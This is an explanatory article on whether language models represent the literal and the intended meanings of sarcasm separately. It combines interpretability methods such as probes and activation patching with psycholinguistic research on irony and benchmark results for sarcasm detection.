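# Sarcasm in language models: are the literal and the intended meaning represented separately?

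## What would it mean for a model to keep two meanings of one sentence?

Sarcasm is the use of cutting words to mock someone or something. Much of it works through verbal irony, in which a speaker says one thing, means something sharply different and expects the audience to notice. Irony differs from lying because the speaker usually needs the listener to see the gap between words and belief, which a liar has to hide. Sarcasm and irony overlap, but either can occur without the other. When a popular teacher apologises for taking a phone call and his pupils reply "I don't know if we can forgive you!", they are being ironic but mocking nobody. The retort often credited to Winston Churchill, "tomorrow I will be sober, and you will still be ugly", is sarcastic but not ironic, since the speaker means every word.

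Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text. The interesting case for them is a remark that is both sarcastic and ironic. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) defines sarcasm as an utterance that looks positive but conveys criticism. According to the paper, to recognise the criticism, a reader needs the words, a sense of how people normally judge such a situation, and some inference about what the speaker intends and feels.

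Suppose Ann is leaving on holiday and says, "What a great start to the holiday." In one version of the story, the railway has just cancelled her train. In the other, the conductor has just given her a free upgrade to first class. The literal evaluation, which is the judgement her words express at face value, is positive in both versions. The intended evaluation, which is the judgement Ann means to convey, is negative after the cancellation and positive after the upgrade. The stories form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under study, which here is the event before the remark. Any difference in how a model processes Ann's words must therefore come from that event.

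Someone who understands the sarcasm can tell you that Ann is not pleased and that her words, taken literally, praise the start of the holiday. A language model may also get both right, but its answers don't show whether it kept both meanings. Ann's words stay in the model's input the whole time, so the model could discard the literal meaning on first reading and work it out again when asked about it. Finding out whether it kept both requires looking at its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate research into the internals of models, includes among its open-ended research questions how a model represents sarcastic intent, whether it maintains separate representations of the literal and the intended meaning, and how context changes the reading.

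### When sarcasm does more than turn good into bad

Ann's remark is the tidy case, and a line of arithmetic covers it. Let L stand for the literal evaluation and I for the intended one, each +1 for good and −1 for bad. Let S be −1 if the remark is sarcastic and +1 if it is sincere. Then

I = L × S.

After the cancellation, L is +1 and S is −1, so I is −1.

Plenty of sarcasm doesn't use literal praise to criticize. Someone who stands in a flooded kitchen and calls it "a little damp" makes a mild complaint but means a severe one, so the literal and intended evaluations are both negative and differ only in strength. "Did you leave any cake for the rest of us?" is literally a request for information, with no evaluation to reverse, but everyone at the table hears a reproach. "You're hopeless at this", said to a friend who has just won her third game in a row, is literally criticism but is meant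 as praise. Whether that last remark counts as sarcasm or only friendly irony depends on how much mockery the definition requires, and a definition that requires positive literal wording excludes it.

The awkward cases help researchers distinguish sarcasm from displeasure. Suppose an experiment contains only positively worded remarks like Ann's. Then L is always +1 and the formula reduces to I = S, so every sarcastic remark is negative in intent and every sincere one is positive. A sarcasm signal, meaning internal activity that marks a sentence as sarcastic whatever its literal or intended evaluation, would look the same as activity that marks the speaker as displeased. Teasing praise can be used to distinguish the two because the speaker is ironic but pleased.

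### How researchers look inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of efforts to reverse-engineer such networks, describe the stream as a shared memory: each layer reads from it and adds its own output, without wiping what was there before. If x₀ is the starting vector for the token "great" and u₁, u₂ and so on are the outputs that successive layers add at that position, then the vector after n layers is

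xₙ = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

A layer can still remove what an earlier layer wrote, but only by adding its opposite, so anything that no layer cancels remains in the sum.

Each layer has two parts. One part, a set of attention heads, copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head computes which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. The other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The news about the train is in tokens before Ann's words, so it can reach "great" or "holiday" only through attention. In models that generate text from left to right, no token draws on later ones, so if the story mentioned the cancellation only after Ann had spoken, the vectors for her words would be identical in both versions.

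Many properties, such as positive sentiment, seem to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. A property increases along its direction, and a vector's position along that direction is a single number, the dot product of the two. Models appear to represent more properties than their vectors have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. As a result, the other properties slightly affect a measurement along any one direction.

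To find a direction, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. They collect vectors from sentences with known labels, fit a weight to each dimension, and test the probe on sentences not used in the fitting. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Sawant and Krejčí point out, not how the model uses it to produce its output. This is a serious limitation when the question is what a model "keeps".

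Activation patching is an intervention in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with the same activation from another run, to see how the output changes. The researcher could run the model on both of Ann's stories, take the vector at "holiday" from the upgrade story, insert it at the same layer in the cancellation story, and ask whether Ann is pleased. If the answer changes from no to yes, the vector carried something that the answer depends on.

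Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do. Removing a direction means subtracting from each activation vector the part that lies along it. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the output towards a property, such as a more cheerful description of Ann's mood. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary use.

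A circuit is a set of components and connections that interventions have shown to carry out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* gives a standard example from the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Tom and Lucy sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Lucy". The paper's explanation involves 28 attention heads in 7 main classes. Roughly, some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the remaining name. If researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads copy it instead, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the ablated part was not being used.

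### Where the two evaluations could be separate

With these parts in view, "separate" turns out to have at least three meanings.

The model could hold both evaluations at once, at different token positions. After the cancellation, the vector at "great" might carry the positive evaluation, and the vector at "holiday" or at the full stop might carry the negative one. Attention could then retrieve whichever one was needed to answer a question.

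The two meanings could also lie along different directions at one position. For sarcastic praise, the vector at the full stop might have a large positive value along a direction that tracks the literal evaluation and a large negative value along another that tracks the intended one. If the directions are perpendicular, a researcher can change one reading without changing the other. If the model had only one direction for both, a literal +1 and an intended −1 would add up to zero, and nobody could recover either from that vector.

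The two meanings could also be carried by different components. One group of heads might write the literal evaluation and another the intended one, both along the same direction. The separation would then be visible in the individual contributions u₁, u₂ and so on, but not in their sum.

A model can have any one of these without the others. For example, it might use a single sentiment direction at every token, with a positive value at "great" and a negative value at "holiday". A researcher who examined only the last token would find a negative value and might wrongly conclude that the model had discarded the literal evaluation.

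### The word "great" and the sentence around it

The token "great" starts with the same vector in both of Ann's stories, and because layers add to the residual stream, much of that vector may survive to the end. A probe for positive words could well respond to "great" in the cancellation story, but it could also respond in "not a great start" and perhaps in "Great Yarmouth". Such a response shows that the probe has found the stored meaning of a word, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that the model represents the literal meaning of the sentence.

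For sarcasm, the literal evaluation that matters is that of the whole utterance. "What a great start to the holiday" and "Not a great start to the holiday" both contain "great" but have opposite literal evaluations. A pattern of activations represents the literal evaluation only if it distinguishes these two sentences regardless of what the speaker intends. A trace of "great" at that word's position is not enough. Any claim that a model "still has the positive meaning" of a sarcastic remark needs checking on this point first, since a trace of the word and a representation of the literal evaluation can look alike on a plot.

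### Five hypotheses about Ann's remark

Suppose a model reads the cancellation story and correctly reports that Ann is annoyed. Five explanations of how it reached that answer seem worth separating. Their names are working labels coined for this question and do not appear as a set in the literature. Psychologists have debated some similar alternatives for human readers.

Under the coexistence hypothesis, the model represents both the literal and the intended evaluation and can use either to answer a question. If Ann is being sarcastic about the start of the holiday, the activations at the end of her sentence encode both that her words praise it and that she is unhappy about it. The model uses the intended evaluation to answer a question about her mood and the literal one to answer a question about her wording. Altering one representation should disrupt the answer that depends on it but not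 the other.

Under the replacement hypothesis, early layers represent the whole sentence as praise, its literal meaning, and later layers overwrite that with the intended complaint. Because each layer only adds to the output of earlier layers, erasing the praise requires a later component to write a vector that cancels it. If the praise can still be read and used, and the complaint merely outweighs it, the two evaluations coexist.

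Under the tagging hypothesis, the model stores the literal evaluation, L, and a sarcasm signal, S, and multiplies them to get the intended evaluation only when an answer needs it. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of L and S has the same sign as their product across all four combinations of good or bad wording with sarcastic or sincere intent. A linear probe for Ann's annoyance would therefore fail on a properly balanced set of sentences, even though the model stores both values needed to derive it.

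According to the direct-reading hypothesis, the model uses context to reach the intended evaluation without ever forming a literal evaluation of the whole sentence. The cancelled train has already made a complaint likely by the time Ann speaks, so the model interprets "What a great start" directly as a complaint, much as it would a stock phrase. The word "great" still leaves a trace of its positive meaning, so a researcher who doesn't distinguish the meaning of the word from that of the utterance will mistake direct reading for coexistence or replacement.

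The shortcut hypothesis says that the model reacts to stylistic cues of sarcasm and doesn't represent the speaker's intention at all. People often say "What a great…" sarcastically, and a model that had learned only this would call Ann sarcastic on the day of her upgrade too. The minimal pair can detect that shortcut, but not a slightly better one that responds whenever a word of praise follows a misfortune. A model using the better shortcut would classify both stories correctly without representing what Ann means.

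More than one of these hypotheses could hold within the same model. A model may well interpret a familiar phrase like "oh, great" directly as sarcasm, but process the literal meaning of a fresher remark first. Models may also differ from one another. Telling the hypotheses apart requires interventions as well as probes.

### Why it matters what a probe picks up

Whether a model keeps both meanings matters in practice when someone tries to read the model's view of its user from its activations. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple, boring and effective. A company might run a probe on its chatbot's activations to check whether the model takes the user to be satisfied. If a user types, "Great, you've deleted my folder," and the activations contain both the literal and the intended evaluation, the probe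 may be tracking either one. Training the probe on sincere sentences would not have prevented this, because the two evaluations agree in those sentences. The probe could then indicate that the user is satisfied while the chatbot writes an apology.

Tagging would cause a different failure. The model might not compute the user's displeasure until it starts to reply, so a probe on the user's message could miss it. If the model relies on shortcuts, it doesn't represent the user's intention at all, and a probe that seems to find that intention is detecting a turn of phrase.

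Sarcasm detectors already have a version of this problem. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* observes that when a detector makes an error, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the semantics, the context or the intention. To address this, the paper assigns literal meaning, context, social expectation and intention to separate language-model agents and computes the difference between their outputs. This design keeps the two meanings apart, but it doesn't show whether a single model would separate them on its own when it reads Ann's sentence. Answering that requires examining the model's activations.

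## Do people keep the literal meaning when they understand sarcasm?

Psychologists and linguists have argued since the 1970s about whether listeners form the literal meaning of a whole remark like Ann's, and whether they keep it once they know what the speaker meant. A listener who correctly reports that Ann is annoyed may have briefly taken her words as praise, or may never have considered that reading. Experimenters have found it much easier to test whether the literal meaning forms than whether it lasts.

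### Six accounts of the listener

The philosopher Paul Grice treated irony as openly breaking the conversational rule that people should say only what they believe. Giora (1995), in *On Irony and Negation*, illustrates this with "What a lovely party!", said at a lousy one. In his account, the listener takes in the literal meaning, sees that the speaker can't believe it, cancels it and looks for a meaning that fits. If Grice is right, irony should take longer to understand than the same words used sincerely, and the literal meaning should be gone once the listener understands the irony.

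Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that the listener gives a sarcastic remark a single interpretation, which includes the speaker's attitude, rather than deciphering two meanings. On their echoic account, the speaker echoes a thought that somebody held or might have held, such as the hope that the party would be lovely, and shows scorn for it. Such a remark should be no harder to understand than a sincere one. If a guest had promised a lovely party beforehand, the echo would be obvious and the irony even easier to understand.

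The psychologist Raymond Gibbs defended the direct access view, which holds that when the context supports sarcasm, listeners reach the sarcastic meaning without first working out the sentence's complete literal meaning. They still have to recognise individual words, such as "lovely".

Rachel Giora, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, proposes in her graded salience hypothesis that the meanings a person has stored in memory always become active first, whatever the context. "Very funny" has a stored ironic sense beside its literal one, so both become active at once. A fresh remark has no stored ironic sense, so its literal meaning comes first and the listener has to infer the irony. Giora also describes irony as indirect negation, a way of denying something without using "not". On this account, the listener needs the literal meaning to judge how far reality falls short of it. The party guest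 therefore conveys the gap between this party and the lovely one that people expected, which is a milder thought than "what a lousy party". Giora and Gur (2003), in *Irony in conversation*, give the general rule that listeners keep any meaning with a role in the final interpretation, while other meanings fade.

Shelly Dews and Ellen Winner also hold that listeners process both meanings, but in *Obligatory processing of literal and nonliteral meanings in verbal irony* (1999) they endorse a model in which people can derive either meaning first or both together. They add that the literal meaning tinges the intended one, so criticism phrased as praise hurts less than direct criticism.

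The parallel constraint satisfaction model has no fixed order either. The words, the event, the speaker's reputation and other cues act at the same time, each favouring one reading, until the listener settles on one. *Saying What You Don't Mean* (Katz, Blasko and Kazmerski, 2004) argues for an interactive model of this kind and reports that people arrive at a sarcastic interpretation early and that gender and social class affect it. The model's weakness is that it doesn't specify the cues or their strengths in advance, so it can fit both quick and slow understanding of sarcasm.

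### Is sarcasm slower to read?

*On the Psycholinguistics of Sarcasm* (Gibbs, 1986) reported six experiments. Three measured how long people took to read sarcastic remarks in stories, such as "You're a fine friend" meaning "You're a bad friend". Gibbs concluded that people don't need to process the literal meaning before they understand the sarcastic one. People also read sarcastic remarks faster when the remarks explicitly echoed a belief, a social norm or an earlier opinion than when the echo was only implicit, as Sperber and Wilson would expect.

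Giora disputed the conclusion using Gibbs's own data, in which ironic remarks took longer than sincere uses of the same sentence. Her comparison holds the wording constant, whereas "You're a fine friend" and "You're a bad friend" differ in wording as well as in sarcasm. Giora and colleagues (2007) added in *Expecting irony* that Gibbs's stories contained a contrast of the sort that typically invites an ironic remark. A defender of direct access can accept that description, since the theory is about supportive contexts. The remaining disagreement is over whether a sufficiently supportive context removes the delay.

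Fein, Yeari and Giora (2015), in *On the priority of salience-based interpretations*, tested whether people still process stored meanings first when the context leads them to expect irony. In one experiment, a speaker introduced his ironic remarks with overt cues to his intent. In another, participants met irony repeatedly and knew that the experiment was about sarcasm. Reading times and word decisions still suggested that participants processed the stored meanings first. The researchers also allowed long processing times to detect any later suppression of the literal meaning, and they found evidence against the suppression that Grice's account requires.

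Eye-tracking records where a reader looks and for how long, so it shows more detail than the reading time for a whole sentence. In *An eye-tracking investigation of written sarcasm comprehension*, readers had early difficulty with unfamiliar sarcastic comments but not with familiar ones, as graded salience predicts. Measures of later processing showed some difficulty with sarcasm in general. Stating the speaker's expectation in the story didn't remove the delay for unfamiliar sarcasm, which fits poorly with Gibbs's finding about echoes.

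On balance, readers seem to take longer to read unfamiliar sarcasm, but we can't tell from reading times what they do with the extra time. They might be cancelling the literal meaning, comparing it with the facts, or wondering why the speaker complained in such an unusual way.

### Looking for both meanings after the remark

*Irony* (Giora and Fein, 1999) used a test that gives more information about which meanings people have in mind. After a story, participants see a string of letters and decide as fast as possible whether it is a word. People recognise a word faster when a related meaning is already active in their minds, so the decision time indirectly measures this activation.

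Forty-eight Hebrew-speaking students read 32 target remarks, each at the end of a story that made it either ironic or sincere. Half the remarks were familiar ironies, which more than half of a separate group had interpreted as ironic without any context. In one story with a less familiar irony, Moshe has eaten pizza, falafel, ice cream and half a birthday cake, and his mother says, "Moshe, I think you should eat something." In the sincere version, he has been doing homework for hours and looks pale. The word related to the literal meaning was "little", and the one related to the ironic meaning was "stop". The string appeared 150 milliseconds after the remark for half the students and 1,000 milliseconds after it for the rest.

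Average decision times for the less familiar ironies, in milliseconds, were:

| Story and test word | 150 ms delay | 1,000 ms delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ironic story, literal word ("little") | 1,055 | 934 |
| Ironic story, ironic word ("stop") | 1,099 | 937 |
| Sincere story, literal word ("little") | 993 | 920 |
| Sincere story, ironic word ("stop") | 1,099 | 1,078 |

At the short delay, students were faster with the literal word in both kinds of story. At the long delay, they were still clearly faster with the literal word in the sincere story, but equally fast with both words in the ironic story. Giora and Fein concluded that the literal meaning had stayed active while the ironic meaning became equally active. For familiar ironies such as "Very funny", they found no reliable difference between the words at either delay, and took this to mean that both meanings were active from the start.

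The claim that the literal meaning stayed active rests on students recognising the literal and ironic words about equally fast. Those times could be similar because both meanings were active or because neither was, and the experiment included no unrelated words to distinguish the two cases. The first and third rows of the table give better evidence that people kept the literal meaning. At the long delay, students recognised the literal word almost as fast after the ironic story (934 milliseconds) as after the sincere one (920 milliseconds), where the speaker intended the literal meaning.

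The stories could also have made some words easier. To check this, Giora and Fein showed 24 other students the stories without the final remarks, and the differences disappeared. But they ran this check only at the 150-millisecond delay, so it doesn't cover the long-delay result, which matters most for retention. That result was also unreliable when they averaged over sentences instead of people, so it might not hold for a new set of remarks. In an earlier study that Giora and Fein describe, the ironic meaning was not available after 1,000 milliseconds but was available after 2,000. They suggest that those participants were tired because they had three times as many texts to read.

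Giora and Fein themselves raise the most serious problem. The word "funny" could speed up responses to "amusing" even if nobody interpreted "Very funny" as a sentence, whereas speeding up "annoying" requires the ironic meaning of the whole remark. This is the human version of confusing the word "great" with Ann's whole sentence. They reply that the literally related word didn't always get the faster response, and that whole sentences also took longer to read in ironic contexts. This supports the order that graded salience predicts, but it is weaker evidence that a literal meaning of the whole sentence was still present a second later.

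Filik and Moxey (2010), in *The on-line processing of written irony*, used pronouns to test whether readers keep the literal meaning. They tracked readers' eyes through ironic or sincere remarks and then through further text in which a pronoun referred back to the remark. If readers had lost the literal interpretation, they should have had trouble with text that relied on it. Readers took longer over the ironic remarks, but their reading times for the later text indicated that both interpretations were equally accessible. Filik and Moxey took this as support for graded salience together with retention of the literal meaning.

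This test is more persuasive evidence of retention than the other because it examines more than single words. But a reader who remembers the wording could reconstruct the literal interpretation when they need it to understand the pronoun, so easy access doesn't necessarily mean that they kept the interpretation all along.

### Does praise soften the blow?

If people keep the literal meaning, it might affect how a remark feels. Dews and Winner had people judge ironic criticism, such as "Fine weather we're having" on a cold, rainy day, and ironic praise, such as "You have a hard life", said to a friend leaving on a luxury holiday. The positive wording made the criticism seem less severe, and the negative wording made the praise seem more critical. Giora cites similar ratings as evidence that listeners don't cancel the literal meaning. In those ratings, people found "You really have no dancing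 talent at all", said after a successful performance, as aggressive as "You are going to look great", said to someone in garish clothes.

If irony mutes both criticism and praise, as the ratings suggest, that is evidence that the literal evaluation influences the listener's impression, but it doesn't show that the listener keeps the literal and intended evaluations separate. Let L be the literal evaluation and I the intended one, as before, and suppose that the listener's impression is I + 0.2L, where 0.2 is an invented weight. Ironic criticism is then muted to −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and ironic praise to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A listener who stored only the −0.8 couldn't tell whether it came from harsh criticism softened by ironic wording or from slightly milder criticism said plainly.

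The ratings also have a social explanation. People may assume that someone who jokes about bad behaviour is less angry than someone who complains outright, which would make the criticism seem milder even if they no longer kept the literal meaning in mind. Ruth Filik's group at the University of Nottingham found that people rated irony as milder than literal language, as in other studies, but had stronger immediate emotional responses to it. Their eye-tracking data suggest that sarcasm is hurtful at first and that people later come to see it as more amusing than literal criticism. This timing also casts doubt on the idea that positive wording automatically softens the remark, because the immediate response should then have been weaker.

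### What brain potentials add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. Researchers average the recordings from many sentences, aligned to the moment when a particular word appears, to get an event-related potential, the brain's typical response to that kind of word. Research on irony has focused mostly on two parts of this response. The N400 is a negative deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected or hard to fit into its context. The P600 is a positive deflection that begins at about 500 milliseconds. Researchers first linked it to grammatical errors and to sentences whose structure the reader has to reinterpret, but later found it for odd meanings too.

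In her doctoral dissertation, Stefanie Regel played 120 short stories to 40 German speakers. In one, Michael joins a long supermarket queue and says, "Das ist ja großartig" ("That's just great"). In the sincere version, he says the same thing when his girlfriend wins a place at drama school. At the last word, irony produced a larger P600 than literal use between 500 and 900 milliseconds, but not a larger N400. It also produced a long-lasting negative shift at the left front of the scalp, starting at about 250 milliseconds. Regel used both ironic and normal intonation for each kind of story, and the intonation made no difference to the response at that word. In *What's behind a P600*, Spotorno and colleagues (2013) also found a larger P600 for irony when they compared the same sentences in ironic and literal contexts.

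The missing N400 probably reflects how predictable the last word was, so it doesn't show that listeners skipped the literal meaning. When Regel prepared the stories, she removed the last word, asked other people to supply it, and kept only the stories in which nearly everyone chose the intended word. On average, 91% supplied it after the ironic stories and 97% after the sincere ones. The word "großartig" was therefore almost as predictable in the supermarket story as in the drama school story, and predictable words produce a small N400 whatever the speaker means by them.

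An N400 effect does sometimes appear with irony. Wang, Astikainen and Li found both larger N400-like activity and a larger P600 when accompanying pictures made spoken remarks ironic.

The P600 is harder to reconcile with the direct access theory. Regel had reasoned that identical brain responses to ironic and literal sentences would support the theory, but the responses differed. A defender could answer that the extra activity reflects work on the speaker's attitude after the listener has already understood the sarcasm. The P600 can't rule this out, because researchers disagree about what it measures. In *Distinguishing Neurocognitive Processes Reflected by P600 Effects*, Regel, Meyer and Gunter (2014) say it is unresolved whether the P600 reflects one common process or several specific ones. Either way, a voltage difference doesn't show whether the listener still holds the literal meaning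 when the extra work ends.

Knowledge of the speaker changes the brain's response to a statement surprisingly early. Regel, Coulson and Gunter (2010), in *The communicative style of a speaker can affect language comprehension?*, introduced participants to one speaker who made 70% of the ironic statements and another who made 30%. Irony from the less ironic speaker produced the usual P600 effect. For the more ironic speaker, ironic and literal statements produced P600s of similar size. The next day, when both speakers were ironic half the time, an earlier response at about 200 milliseconds was larger for statements that matched the speaker's established style. These results fit the constraint satisfaction model well, but they are a problem for any strict literal-first account in which knowledge of the speaker has no effect until the literal analysis is over.

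### When the listener doubts that anyone meant it

Understanding irony also requires the listener to believe that the mismatch was deliberate. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, varied this belief while keeping the words the same. Their 59 Mandarin-speaking participants read exchanges such as "I ate fried chicken all day today", followed by the reply "You ate so healthily!" The experimenters had scripted all the replies, but 30 participants believed that a person had written them and 29 believed that an AI companion had.

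When participants were later asked to explain the mismatched replies, they chose "irony" 842 times for the supposed human and 634 times for the supposed AI. They chose "misunderstanding" 177 times for the human and 455 times for the AI. The P600 difference between ironic and literal replies was 0.62 microvolts for the human and 0.35 for the AI. A difference at about 200 milliseconds was also smaller for the AI. Between 300 and 450 milliseconds, irony produced a positive shift, whereas an N400 would have been negative. This shift was about the same size in both groups.

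The clash between "healthily" and fried chicken was the same for all participants, so the change in the P600 must come from what they believed about the author. The averages included replies that participants later called misunderstandings, so the smaller effect for the AI could mean that people did less interpretive work on every ironic reply or that they did the usual work on fewer of them. This matters for research on models because a reader can notice a clash between words and facts without recognising irony, as when they think the AI has made a mistake.

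A much larger study of individual differences also links irony to reasoning about people. According to Nautilus' *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines* (2025), the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues gave 376 people an eight-hour battery of 20 tasks, including irony, indirect requests, metaphor and humour. They used people's strengths and weaknesses to sort the abilities into three groups, and repeated the result with 400 others. The groups were: grasping social conventions, interpreting intonation, and drawing causal inferences from knowledge of the world. Irony belongs to the first group, which requires reasoning about other people's mental states. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, doesn't favour any of the six accounts, because it measured how well people understood irony and not what they did with its literal meaning. It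 suggests that understanding nonliteral language isn't a single skill. Regel reviews a study that also supports this, in which patients with damage to the right hemisphere of the brain had more trouble with sarcasm than with metaphor.

### From theories of people to hypotheses about models

Each account of human listeners has a nearest neighbour among the five hypotheses about models, though none of the matches is exact.

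| Account | Nearest hypothesis | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | Replacement | His account may describe the logic of the inference rather than the order of mental events. |
| Sperber and Wilson | Direct reading | An echoed thought plus scorn for it looks rather like a literal evaluation plus a sarcasm signal. |
| Gibbs | Direct reading | It allows the listener to work out the literal meaning later. |
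| Giora | Coexistence | The literal meaning of a fresh remark has a head start. |
| Dews and Winner | Coexistence | One blended evaluation could also produce muting. |
| Parallel constraint satisfaction | Coexistence, while the readings compete | With strong enough cues, the literal reading may hardly form. |

No human theory fully matches tagging. The echoic account has the right elements, but its listener understands the speaker's scorn immediately, without waiting for a question. The shortcut hypothesis has no human counterpart either, because in every account the listener is trying to work out what the speaker meant. The closest human case is "Very funny", which people read as ironic even without a story for context.

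The human evidence mildly favours the view that people keep both the literal and the intended meaning of unfamiliar remarks, mainly because of the pronoun study and the long-delay word decisions. The support is only mild because it rests on ties and lacks some controls. It also doesn't show what a language model does.

### Why a millisecond is not a layer

A transformer's early and late layers don't correspond to the first and last moments of human comprehension, because a transformer processes the story in a different order. Finding praise at layer 5 and a complaint at layer 20 therefore wouldn't by itself support Grice.

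A person who reads about Ann has understood that the cancelled train is bad news before she speaks, but in a transformer, the vector for "great" at layer 5 can draw only on what the first four layers have computed about the cancellation. If those layers haven't yet represented it as bad news, the model may represent the remark as praise at layer 5 simply because it lacks that context. The word "great" also starts with the same vector in both stories, so some form of "literal first" is guaranteed at the bottom of the model and isn't evidence of how the model interprets the sentence.

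Readers slow down for unfamiliar sarcasm, but a standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, however difficult the remark is. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use more tokens on a difficult remark, and those extra tokens are a closer parallel to a reader's extra time.

A model has no single equivalent of the one-second delay that Giora and Fein left between the remark and the test word. The delay might correspond to later layers at the end of Ann's sentence, or to the tokens after it. The choice could change the result, because later tokens can still retrieve a literal evaluation that is missing from the last layer at the full stop.

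## How well do language models recover the intended meaning?

Researchers can test whether a model understands a remark like Ann's by asking it to label the remark sarcastic or sincere, choose what she meant from a list, or explain the remark in its own words. Papers describe all three as "understanding sarcasm", but a model can do well at one and badly at another. The label is a yes-or-no answer, which the model may be able to guess from the phrase "What a great…" alone. To choose "Ann is annoyed", it has to work out how Ann feels about the situation, unless the other options are poor enough to eliminate. A good explanation would say that Ann literally praises the start of the holiday but means the opposite, and would cite the cancelled train as evidence.

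### Choosing what the speaker meant

In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave the same questions to people and language models. Kang recruited 32 native English speakers and excluded eight who didn't finish and four who failed an attention check, leaving 20. In one question, a driver misses a turn and Sarah, with a raised eyebrow, says, "Wow, you're the best driver I've ever seen!" Participants decide whether Sarah was praising the person's driving or thought the person was not a good driver.

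People got 99.2% of the sarcasm questions right, a higher score than for any other kind of implied meaning in the study. The percentages suggest there were only six such questions, three with sarcastic remarks and three with literal ones, so the 20 people made one mistake in 120 answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got all six right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash missed only one, which had a sarcastic remark. GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, two older models that Kang tested with a different measure, each got four right (66.7%). Someone tossing a coin would get at least four right about a third of the time.

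The questions may also be easier than they look. In the literal version of Sarah's story, she says "worst" instead of "best", and the correct answer is again that she thought the person was not a good driver. A model could therefore answer both versions from the missed turn alone. Ann's two stories don't have this problem because her words stay the same while the event changes. Kang also used ChatGPT to help produce the questions, and synthetic sarcasm may be more obvious than human-written sarcasm.

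GPT-4o-mini did much worse on a larger test. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) used 125 irony questions from PragMega, a collection of short stories with multiple-choice questions. In one story, two children fight in the back seat of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options include that he doesn't want to listen to the argument, that he enjoys it, and that the air conditioning is keeping everyone cool. GPT-4o-mini got 55% of the 125 questions right when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. PragMega's questions have more options than Kang's, and Kang's prompt also explained the difference between literal and implied meaning, which probably helped. Neither 55% nor 100% reliably measures how well the model understands sarcasm in general.

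### When surprisal and answers disagree

Kang scored GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on the answers they gave, but used surprisal for GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is, given the text around it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | context).

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Combining the surprisals of all the tokens in an interpretation gives its score. Kang counted a model as right if it gave the intended interpretation a lower surprisal than the alternative.

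Such a score also depends on the length and wording of the interpretation. Suppose that "Sarah praised the person's driving skills" scores 30 bits and "Sarah thought the person was not a good driver" scores 34 (both numbers are invented). The model counts as wrong, but the extra four bits may reflect only a longer sentence or a less common phrase. Wording matters less if the model has to reply "Interpretation 1" or "Interpretation 2", because it chooses between two short labels. However, its replies can have other biases, such as favoring whichever option comes first, and they depend on how well it follows instructions.

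Kang concludes that surprisal does not capture a human-like understanding of implied meaning. That may be right, but Kang did not run both tests on any one model, so the poor results could come from the measure or from the models. GPT-Neo and RoBERTa also answered only 46.7% of the study's literal questions correctly, and those had no implied meaning to infer, so their low scores are little evidence about sarcasm in particular. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and GPT-Neo from 2021, and even GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were about two years old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

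### Labelling a text as sarcastic

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 11 large language models label sarcasm in texts from six datasets, and compared them with smaller models trained on labelled examples. One of its measures was F1, which combines precision (the share of texts labelled sarcastic that really are) and recall (the share of sarcastic texts that the model finds). On a set of forum debates, GPT-4 Turbo scored 78.7 without any examples, against 69.9 for a trained RoBERTa. On iSarcasmEval, where writers labelled their own texts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 39.8 and RoBERTa 63.5.

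Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of sarcasm detection, as the results for Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, show. Without examples, it classified nearly every text in iSarcasmEval as sarcastic, so its recall was 100%, but its precision was 12.8% and its accuracy 13.4%. When the researchers added two labelled examples to the prompt, accuracy rose to 84.6%, but recall fell to 7.9%. About 13% of the texts were sarcastic, so a program that classified every text as sincere would have been about 87% accurate. The two examples mostly changed how readily the model classified texts as sarcastic.

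*SarcasmBench* concluded that large language models lagged behind the smaller trained models, but that conclusion is now dated. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 73.1% accuracy on three datasets without training on any of them, while BERT, another of the smaller trained models, averaged 71.8%. BERT was still slightly more accurate on two of the three. GPT-4.1-mini came out in April 2025 and is several generations old, so current frontier models may well do better.

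### Whose label is right?

A model's score also depends on who decided that the text was sarcastic. Some datasets rely on the author's own hashtag, such as #sarcasm. Others remove the hashtag and ask outsiders to judge the remaining text. Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, studied cases where speakers and observers disagree. Observers were more likely to miss sarcasm when the speaker's annoyance didn't match the amount of sarcasm in the remark, as might happen when someone barely annoyed says something cutting. Models also did worse on these remarks, and on remarks that observers disagreed about.

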